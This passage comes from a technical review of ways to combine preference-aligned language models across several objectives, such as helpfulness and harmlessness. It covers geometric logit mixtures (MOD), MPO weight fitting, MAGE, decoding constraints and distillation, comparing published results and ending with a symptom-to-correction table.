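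MODPO uses the log-ratio of the mixture's first component as the reward for the first objective, then trains on the second objective's preference comparisons with DPO. An error in the first component therefore affects both the mixture and the MODPO baseline, so comparing them may not reveal it.

MODPO may also be a weak baseline. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on the Helpful Assistant task, starting from Zephyr-7B. With three objectives, MODPO scored 0.04 for helpfulness, −0.09 for humour and 0.08 for harmlessness. Plain DPO, trained only on pairs where the objectives agreed, scored 0.18, 0.09 and 0.11. These figures come from the developers of a competing method, who used a different base model, but they suggest that nearly matching MODPO is a modest achievement.

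A third experiment tested components that were deliberately under-trained. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on HelpSteer, a dataset that rates responses on several attributes, and trained DPO components for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, stopping after three epochs. The equal mixture beat each specialist on the specialist's own attribute:

| Attribute | Specialist | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
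| Helpfulness | 66.74 | 67.29 |
| Complexity | 40.96 | 41.31 |
| Verbosity | 44.90 | 45.59 |

Exact components could not produce this pattern if they shared a β and their rewards were roughly normal. On reward r_i, specialist i would gain Var(r_i)/β over the reference, and the mixture would gain Cov(r_i, r̄)/β, where r̄ is the average reward. Summed over the three objectives, the mixture's gains cannot exceed the specialists', so at least one specialist would do at least as well as the mixture on its own attribute. Independent training errors that cancel in the mixture could explain the result. But the mixture's leads are all below 0.7 points, measured by a reward model on 200 prompts and reported without error bars.

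The same experiment includes an accidental test of the assumption that all components use reverse KL. Shi and colleagues trained another set of components with a penalty based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric alternative. For numerical stability, they combined these with the ordinary product instead of the formula from their theory. The mixture still averaged 59.41 over five attributes, against 58.48 for the best component. The wrong formula evidently did not ruin this mixture, but only a run with the right one would show how much it lowered the score.

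The components in each of these experiments shared a reference model and a training recipe, so the experiments tested the theory under imperfect optimisation but not under mismatched references or KL strengths. The Tülu mixture did test mismatched models, but without a retrained baseline for comparison.

### Later comparisons

Two 2026 papers discuss MOD but do not compare their own methods with it. Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO with retraining, two forms of parameter averaging and two single-model methods. Agnihotri and colleagues compared MOPO with MODPO, DPO on agreed pairs and two methods that condition a model on the user's preferences. MOPO maximises one objective while keeping the others above chosen thresholds, because users find it hard to say what a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness means.

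MOD and MAESTRO both beat parameter averaging, but the base models, training runs and prompts differ too much to rank the two methods from these results.

Agnihotri and colleagues' results show that a multi-objective method can pass the test that MOD's mixtures failed. At equal weights, MOPO had an average reward of 0.26, compared with 0.04 for their best single-objective model. All the other multi-objective methods except MODPO also beat that single-objective model.

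Their appendix contains a proof that existing methods are suboptimal, but it covers only parameter averaging and follows a proof by Shi and colleagues. The appendix also gives the geometric mixture as the optimal policy under reverse KL. In the proof's example, three responses are equally likely under the reference model, β is 1, and each of three rewards gives 1 to a different response and 0 to the others. With reward weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the optimal policy has probabilities of 0.23, 0.32 and 0.45, and the geometric mixture matches it exactly. Averaging the parameters of a small two-layer network with the same weights gives 0.27, 0.30 and 0.42, and no other averaging weights reach the optimum.

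In practice, MOD and parameter averaging may differ little. Shi and colleagues also trained two T5-Large models, one for relevance and one for factuality, and the two methods performed about equally well on them. Averaging fell behind only after they reversed the signs of some attention parameters in one model, which doesn't change that model's own output. Averaging needs one forward pass per token regardless of the number of components, so it belongs in any comparison with a mixture.

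### Multiplying or averaging probabilities

People also mix models hoping for more accurate text. In *Information from coincidences*, Balsubramani (2026) tested whether multiplying next-token probabilities predicts the right token better than averaging them. The test combined GPT-2's predictions for three paraphrases of each prompt, rather than predictions from three models. The 464 prompts covered capitals, planets, colours, chemical symbols and arithmetic. On capitals, multiplying did significantly worse than averaging.

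Let Z be the sum of Π_i π_i(s)^(w_i) over all possible next tokens s. The mixture's negative log-probability for the correct token is the weighted average of the components' negative log-probabilities, plus log Z. Z is never more than 1, so multiplying always does at least as well as the components do on average. Averaging the probabilities has the same guarantee but loses less when one component is badly wrong. If two equally weighted models give the correct token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, averaging gives 0.26. Multiplying gives 0.1/Z, which is better only if Z is below 0.38, meaning that the models disagree strongly about the other tokens too.

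GPT-2 with three paraphrases is only loosely comparable to three aligned models, and predicting one factual token involves no trade-off between rewards. The result is mainly a reason not to assume that a product of models will be more accurate.

The bonus also measures how much the components disagree, just as −log F did for reference models. A decoder can compute it at every token from logits it already has, with almost no extra computation, and a high value marks a token where the mixture is a compromise. In Balsubramani's tests on GPT-2 and three small Pythia models, agreement tended to be higher at function words such as "to" and "the" than at nouns and verbs. An average over a whole response can therefore hide the few tokens where the models disagree, so the largest values are worth inspecting.

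### A short test list

These checks take much less work than training another model, and each can catch a fault that the others miss:

1. Give each component all the weight in turn. With greedy decoding, the mixture should reproduce that component's text token for token. A difference usually means a mistake in the prompt format, the vocabulary or the code. Then compare the mixed settings with the best single component and with random choice.
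2. Move weight gradually from one component to another. For two exact components with equal β, the first reward minus the second should never fall, even if one reward does. In Shi and colleagues' experiment with negative weights, helpfulness minus harmlessness rose from 15.5 at (1, 0) to 22.5 at (4, −3), then slipped to 22.4 at (5, −4). The last change is too small to count as a failure on 200 prompts.
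3. Measure the KL divergence from the reference. Greedy search defines no distribution to measure, but normalising the product at each token does. Sample responses from that distribution and average their log-probability under the mixture minus that under the reference. Compare rewards only between models with similar divergences.
4. Read the text, especially at extreme weights and where −log Z is high. Repetition, invented words and responses that fail to end can all coexist with a high reward. Perplexity under a model outside the mixture helps to find bad samples, though it also penalises unusual but good writing.
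5. Score the responses with judges that played no part in training. Lee and colleagues rescored their models' existing responses for harmlessness and helpfulness with new reward models. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but the scores of Rewards-in-Context collapsed, although it had done well under the original reward models. Human raters should check a sample too, because two reward models can share the same mistake.

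## Corrections when changing the exponents by formula is not enough

The corrected exponents depend on an effective β for every component, the right reference checkpoints, and log-ratios that follow the reward reasonably well. A user who lacks any of these can fit the weights to data, restrict which tokens the decoder may choose, or train a new model.

### Mixing Preference Optimization

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, fit the weights from the component models alone, without reward models. Their method, Mixing Preference Optimization (MPO), suits cases where nobody has chosen weights. It tries to make the worst-served objective as good as possible. To put the rewards on one scale, it first normalises each of them:

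r̃_i(x, y) = r_i(x, y) − β · log E_ρ[exp(r_i(x, y)/β)]

The goal is then

maximise over π:  min over i of E[r̃_i(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ ρ)

Wang and colleagues prove that if the components are exact optima with the same reference and the same β, the solution is a geometric mixture of them. Its weights are the ones that minimise the average of log Z(x, w) over prompts, where Z(x, w) = Σ_y Π_i π_i(y|x)^(w_i). They find these weights by mirror descent, a form of gradient descent that multiplies the weights instead of adding to them:

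1. Start with equal weights.
2. Pick a prompt and sample m responses from the reference.
3. For each response, compute Π_i [π_i(y|x)/ρ(y|x)]^(w_i). The average over the m responses estimates Z.
4. Take the logarithm of that average and compute its gradient. For weight i, the gradient is the average log-ratio of component i, counting each response in proportion to its product from step 3.
5. Multiply each weight by exp(−η · gradient), where η is the step size, and rescale the weights to sum to one.
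6. Repeat for T rounds and return the average of the weights over all the rounds.

Step 3 of the published MPO pseudocode leaves out the division by ρ, although the formula behind it includes the division. Without it, samples from ρ don't estimate Z, so implementations need to restore it.

One part of the expected error in the minimized quantity shrinks as 1/√T and another as 1/m. The samples must also include responses that the mixture favors, which is difficult when the mixture is far from the reference.

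### What the fitted weights mean

For an exact optimum, the normalised reward r̃_i equals β times the log-ratio of component i, with no constant left over. Substituting this into MPO's objective gives

E[r̃_i(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ ρ) = −β · KL(π ‖ π_i)

The rewards and the reference both drop out, so MPO minimizes the policy's largest divergence from any component.

The weights confirm this. The derivative of the average log Z with respect to w_i is the average of log π_i over the mixture's responses. At the minimum, this average must be the same for every component with a positive weight, because otherwise moving weight between two of them would lower log Z further. The divergence of the mixture from component i is

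KL(π_w ‖ π_i) = E_w[log π_w] − E_w[log π_i]

so all the components with positive weight are equally far from the mixture, averaged over prompts. A component with zero weight is at the same distance or closer.

This holds for any set of models, however badly they were trained, so the fitted weights may not match anyone's priorities. In the earlier example with different KL strengths, the helpfulness model gave response A a probability of 0.73 and the harmlessness model gave it 0.40. MPO would give helpfulness a weight of 0.49 and A a probability of 0.57. Both models are then 0.059 nats from the mixture, but the mixture still favors A, which has the lower combined reward. MPO barely corrects the mismatch in β because a mixture equally far from two fairly similar models always has nearly equal weights.

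MPO helps somewhat when one component is badly overfitted. In the DPO example, overfitting raised one model's log-odds for A from 2.8 to 11, while the other model's were −4. MPO lowers the overfitted model's weight to 0.33, which reduces A's probability from 0.97 to 0.73. The exact components with equal weights would give 0.35.

### How MPO performed

Wang and colleagues split a dataset of preference comparisons into helpful, harmless and humorous parts and trained a DPO component on each, starting from Qwen 2.5 7B. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared each model's responses with the reference model's. The table gives win rates in percent, ignoring ties. MaxMin-RLHF is a retraining method that maximises the lowest reward.

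| β | Model | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Best single component (humour) | 44.4 | 46.5 | 56.5 | 44.4 |
| 0.1 | Parameter averaging | 44.8 | 59.4 | 56.4 | 44.8 |
| 0.1 | MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6 | 56.1 | 51.4 | 44.6 |
| 0.1 | MPO | 46.3 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 46.3 |
| 0.5 | Best single component (helpfulness) | 56.1 | 47.6 | 48.8 | 47.6 |
| 0.5 | Parameter averaging | 51.9 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
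| 0.5 | MaxMin-RLHF | 46.1 | 53.8 | 54.8 | 46.1 |
| 0.5 | MPO | 54.9 | 53.1 | 57.1 | 53.1 |

MPO had the highest minimum at both KL strengths, as intended. At β = 0.1 it led by 1.5 points but still lost to the reference on helpfulness, and parameter averaging had a higher average over the three objectives (53.5 against 51.2). The table has no error bars and lacks the most useful control, a geometric mixture with equal weights. Parameter averaging used equal weights, so MPO's lead could come from multiplying probabilities, from fitting the weights, or from both.

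At β = 0.1, the weight on the humour model fell to about zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmlessness model was already funny enough to replace it. The condition for a zero weight implies only that the humour model was no further from the mixture than the others. At β = 0.5, removing the humour model lowered the mixture's humour score from 0.19 to −0.10 standard deviations relative to the reference, so it must have had non-negligible weight. The two runs had the same objectives and differed only in how the components were trained.

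MPO is therefore a reasonable neutral starting point for someone with no stated priorities and no reward models. However, it does not correct for mismatched references or KL strengths, and adding a component requires refitting all the weights.

### Fitting weights to held-out data

If the user has priorities, one approach is to try several sets of exponents on held-out prompts and keep the set that scores highest on the target objective. This corrects any error that changing the exponents can fix, whatever its cause. It needs a reward model for each objective and new responses for every setting, so 11 settings on 200 prompts require 2,200 responses. Without the KL penalty in the score, the search will drift towards extreme exponents. The search can also pick exponents that exploit a flaw in a reward model.

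Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, warn that weights chosen this way may suit the validation prompts but not users' prompts. Their alternative adjusts the weights during decoding to protect the worst-served objective, but it needs a trained value model for each objective.

Perplexity is easier to use because it needs example responses but no reward models or new text. The mixture's negative log-probability for an example is log Z plus the weighted sum of the components' negative log-probabilities. MPO minimises only log Z, so it doesn't use examples of desired responses, whereas fitting to examples minimises the sum of both terms. This sum is convex in the exponents, so an ordinary optimiser can find the minimum. A token-level decoder can compute its normaliser exactly. However, perplexity rewards imitating the examples'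 wording as well as their balance of objectives. Son and colleagues also describe a method that picks weights by the perplexity of the prompt itself, but a model can be familiar with a prompt's subject and still serve the wrong objective.

Comparisons of overall quality are probably the best data for this purpose. The fit that estimates one component's β from human choices extends to several components: choose the numbers b_i that minimise

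−Σ log σ(Σ_i b_i · Δu_i)

where Δu_i is the difference between the two responses' log-ratios under component i. Each b_i estimates w_i · β_i, in the units of the people's choices, so dividing it by the target β gives the exponent directly. The people making the comparisons supply the priorities, and the regression supplies the scale. This follows from the algebra of the exact optimum, and none of the papers discussed here tests it on a mixture.

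Some evidence from outside alignment suggests that simple estimates can come close to the best weight. *PAIR* (2026) combines the logits of a reading stream and a reasoning stream to imitate a model that sees a whole long document. It measures each stream's KL divergence from that model and gives more weight to the stream with the smaller error. On four benchmarks, the estimated weights were 0.70, 0.67, 0.75 and 0.83, while the best tested weights were 0.75, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.85. An alignment mixture has no model to imitate unless someone retrains one, but retraining at a single weighting could still provide a way to calibrate the exponents for other weightings.

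The best exponent can also vary from token to token. *On Giant's Shoulders* (2024) addresses this for proxy-tuning. At each token, it chooses the exponent that moves the large model about as far from its base as tuning moved the small model, measured by KL divergence in both directions. This suits transferring a single log-ratio, but if the exponents in a mixture changed at every token, the output would no longer correspond to a fixed trade-off between rewards.

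### Restricting the decoder

Fitted weights cannot prevent damage from a few bad tokens, such as those whose scores become huge when the decoder divides by a tiny probability. The usual safeguard is the cut-off described earlier, which removes tokens that are much less likely under a trusted model than its top choice. *PromptCD* (2026) calls this the adaptive plausibility constraint.

Tests of this constraint need a control because the constraint changes the output even without mixing. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) examines contrastive decoding, which subtracts one set of logits from another, in models that take images as input. Contrastive decoding normally includes the constraint, and a strict constraint pushes sampling towards greedy search. The study therefore also tests the constraint without the subtraction, and describes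 the gains usually credited to the subtraction as spurious. A user who samples from a mixture should run the same control. Under greedy decoding, the constraint changes the output only when it removes the token that would otherwise have been chosen.

*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) reports a test closer to mixing, which limits the ratio of the large base model's probabilities to the small one's in the proxy-tuning formula. The method finds the smallest set of tokens whose total probability under the small tuned model exceeds p, and truncates the ratio for all other tokens. Truncating with p at 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8 slightly reduced the number of factual errors GPT-4 found, but the untruncated version already did fairly well. This suggests that exploding ratios were a minor problem in that experiment, where the ratio had an exponent of one.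 They should matter more when a reference has a negative exponent or several ratios are multiplied together.

Another option is to cap each component's log-ratio, for instance between −3 and 3 nats per token. This also limits how strongly one model can suppress what another prefers. In the earlier malware example, the equal mixture refused only about 1% of the time. If we treat refusal as a single choice and the reference refuses half the time, the cap raises the refusal rate to about 50%, because the capped log-ratios of the coding and safety models roughly cancel.

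One drawback of the cap is that it would block the four hash signs that the small maths model led the large ones to write, since a factor of 20 is not enough to make a token likely when the base almost never uses it. The cap also limits each token rather than the whole response, so 200 capped tokens can still add up to 600 nats. Nobody appears to have tested a hard cap on mixtures of aligned models, so trying one would be an experiment.

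Lowering extrapolating exponents, which amounts to raising the target β, has better support. The closest test is the DeRa experiments, where large exponents generally gave worse results than moderate ones. No published experiment isolates this change in a mixture with several objectives.

### Training better ingredients

Some mixtures produce poor text at every weighting. In *EMORL* (2025), a logit mixture based on Shi and colleagues' method reached at most 0.59 on its objectives and only 0.16 on fluency. Combining the models' hidden states, the internal vectors from which they compute logits, worked better. *EMORL* attributes the poor fluency to merging disconnected distributions. That explanation is incomplete, because logits are a linear function of the final hidden states, so averaging those states is equivalent to averaging the logits if the models share an output layer. The large difference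 in results suggests that the output layers, the weights or the point of combination also differed.

*Merge and Guide* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that logit mixing depends too heavily on fixed specialists. Its two-stage method, MAGE, replaces both the specialists and the base.

The first, Bone Soup, trains each model with PPO on a blend of rewards instead of a single one. With two objectives, one model might train on a reward that is 70% helpfulness and 30% harmlessness, and the other on the reverse. For each set of user weights, Bone Soup averages the models' parameters into a base model, using coefficients that make the blends add up to those weights. A user who wants 60% helpfulness gets coefficients of 0.75 and 0.25.

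The second stage steers this base with a guidance model. This can be a value model that predicts the final reward for each possible next token, or the log-ratio between the tuned models and their reference. Guidance models for different objectives can also be averaged into one.

Xie and colleagues compared the methods by hypervolume, the area of reward combinations that a method's results match or exceed. All the models in the table are based on Llama 2 7B.

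| Trade-off | MOD | Retrained models | Bone Soup alone | Best version of MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless | 6.22 | 5.84 | 6.87 | 7.18 |
| Helpful and humorous | 8.22 | 8.39 | 9.46 | 10.95 |
| Faithful and preferred summaries | 2.02 | 2.03 | 2.56 | 2.72 |

MOD roughly matched the retrained models, but the comparison favours MOD. The retrained models had only five or six points on each trade-off curve, against ten or eleven for MOD, and fewer points usually cover less area. MAGE beat both by a wide margin. Bone Soup accounts for about two thirds or more of MAGE's lead over MOD on two of the trade-offs, and a little under half on the trade-off between helpfulness and humour.

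Part of the lead may come from moving further from the reference. Bone Soup extrapolates its averaged parameters by 10% to 50%, and MAGE then adds guidance, with both strengths chosen on validation data. If the base were the exact optimum for the user's weights, adding its own log-ratio would only lower β, and a MOD user could do the same by raising the exponents. The reported rewards leave out the KL penalty, so a fair comparison would first match the methods' divergences from the reference.

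MAGE with a merged guide runs two or three models per token, however many objectives there are. Each value model took 22 GPU-hours to train, while the log-ratio guide needs no training beyond the first stage.

A geometric mixture could also use blended components. Exact ones would give the same optimum as specialists, but real ones would amplify errors at extreme weights. With the 70/30 blends, a user who wants only helpfulness needs exponents of 1.75 and −0.75, and independent errors then cause about 3.6 times the loss of a single model. So blending is worthwhile for logit mixing only if it makes the components better or if users mostly want balanced weights. Xie and colleagues did find that PPO was more stable with blended rewards, with fewer sudden jumps in KL divergence.

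Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, reached a similar conclusion for supervised fine-tuning. They trained a maths model and a code model from Qwen3-4B-Base and averaged their parameters. As the code model's share of the average rose, accuracy on a maths benchmark fell from about 85% to below 50%. When they instead trained each model on 70% data from its own field and 30% from the other, the averaged models stayed good at both tasks over a wide range of shares.

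Their full method repeats this in rounds. Each round trains the branches, tests many averages of them, makes the best average the next starting point, and adjusts every branch's data mixture. The method had the best average score on both base models tested, and used 70% to 75% of the training budget of the ordinary specialists. A single-round version used twice that budget. The recipe also worked on a 0.5-billion-parameter model without a new search. It averaged 37.5 against 34.1 for a uniform merge, though its maths score was five points lower.

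Nobody has tested whether this carries over to logits. Kim and colleagues attribute the failure of specialists to parameters that drift into incompatible regions, a problem that a geometric mixture might avoid because it doesn't average parameters. But the code specialist alone scored only 54% in maths, so a logit mixture that gave it a large weight would probably suffer too. Mixing logits probably wouldn't fix their other failure either, in which merging a model trained to reason at length with one trained to answer directly produced a model that ignored the requested mode. Neither specialist had learned to switch modes, and multiplying their probabilities can't add that ability. Mixing the logits of their existing models would answer the question with little effort.

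### Distilling the specialists into one model

Distillation trains a new model to imitate the specialists. *Knowledge Fusion of Large Language Models* (2024) tested this with three copies of a 1-billion-parameter model, each trained further on a different kind of text. The distilled model had lower average perplexity than either a weighted average of the three models' probabilities or a merge of their parameters. But only the distilled model had trained on another 0.1 billion tokens of the same three kinds of text, so some of the gain may come from the extra data.

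In more recent work, the student writes the responses and the specialists supply target probabilities for each token. This trains it on the text it actually produces. The designs differ mainly in how they combine the teachers:

- *SMOPD* (2026) averages the teachers' probabilities with equal weights, using only each teacher's most likely tokens, and continues reinforcement learning on all the rewards at the same time.
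- *Motif 3* (2026) sends each prompt to one of seven specialists according to its subject. Training uses batches of 512 responses and drops both the task rewards and the KL penalty. This works when each prompt belongs to one field, but not when a single answer must be both helpful and harmless.
- Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, rank the objectives. Each response goes to the specialist for the highest-ranked objective that it fails. Their method, LMOPD, also removes any part of that specialist's log-ratio that opposes a higher-ranked specialist.

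Jang and colleagues tested LMOPD on maths problems with a 30-billion-parameter model. The table shows how much of the best specialist's improvement each model kept when there were two specialists, one for capability and one for conciseness.

| Model | Accuracy | Reasoning quality | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability specialist alone | 100% | 100% | 39% |
| Parameter averaging, 2:1 | 73% | 84% | 44% |
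| LMOPD | 103% | 103% | 47% |

LMOPD kept the important skills better than averaging did, although the standard errors on accuracy are about 15 points. Compared with using the capability specialist alone, it gained only eight points of conciseness. With four specialists, it kept 91% of the accuracy gain, while no other combined model kept more than 57%. But the reasoning-correctness specialist alone averaged 42% over the five measures, compared with 40% for LMOPD. As with MOD, the comparison should include the best single component.

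Distillation took 40 to 80 steps, on top of the 300 used to train each specialist. The student runs as fast as any single model of its size, but it supports only one set of mixing weights. It also copies its teachers' mistakes, including any faults in the target geometric mixture, so the corrections should be made before distillation.

### From symptom to correction

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
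|---|---|---|
| Results bunch towards one objective over most of the weight range | Different KL strengths or reward scales | Measure the slopes and correct the exponents |
| Raising a weight also changes unrelated knowledge or style | Different references | Apply log-ratios to one chosen reference |
| Log-ratios scatter widely around the reward | Random training error | Lower the exponents, or train that component again |
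| Odd tokens appear, mostly with negative exponents | Division by tiny probabilities | Raise the target β, then add a plausibility limit |
| One model blocks a response that the others strongly favor | Lost or displaced responses | Retrain that model on data that include such responses; a cap is an untested stopgap |
| Nobody can state weights, but people can compare responses | Unknown priorities | Fit the exponents to the comparisons |
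| There are no stated weights and no comparisons | Unknown priorities | Start from MPO or equal weights |
| Specialists are good alone but poor together | Each has lost the others' skills | Train components on blended data |
| The mixture is good but too slow | Several models run for every token | Distil it at the chosen weights |

Retraining on the weighted reward is better when users need only a few fixed trade-offs. Lee and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models took about nine GPU-hours each to retrain, less than half the time needed to train one of MAGE's value models, though the hardware and tasks may differ. Retraining is also better when no component has the wanted behavior, or when the mixture still performs worse than the best single component at the same divergence from the reference.

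Retraining does not remove the problem of reward scales. Jang and colleagues normalised each reward, then retrained their model with equal weights on accuracy, reasoning quality and conciseness. The average response shrank from 16,300 tokens to 6,200, and accuracy fell from 71% to 56%. Giving the accuracy reward 25 times the weight of each other reward raised accuracy back to 70%.
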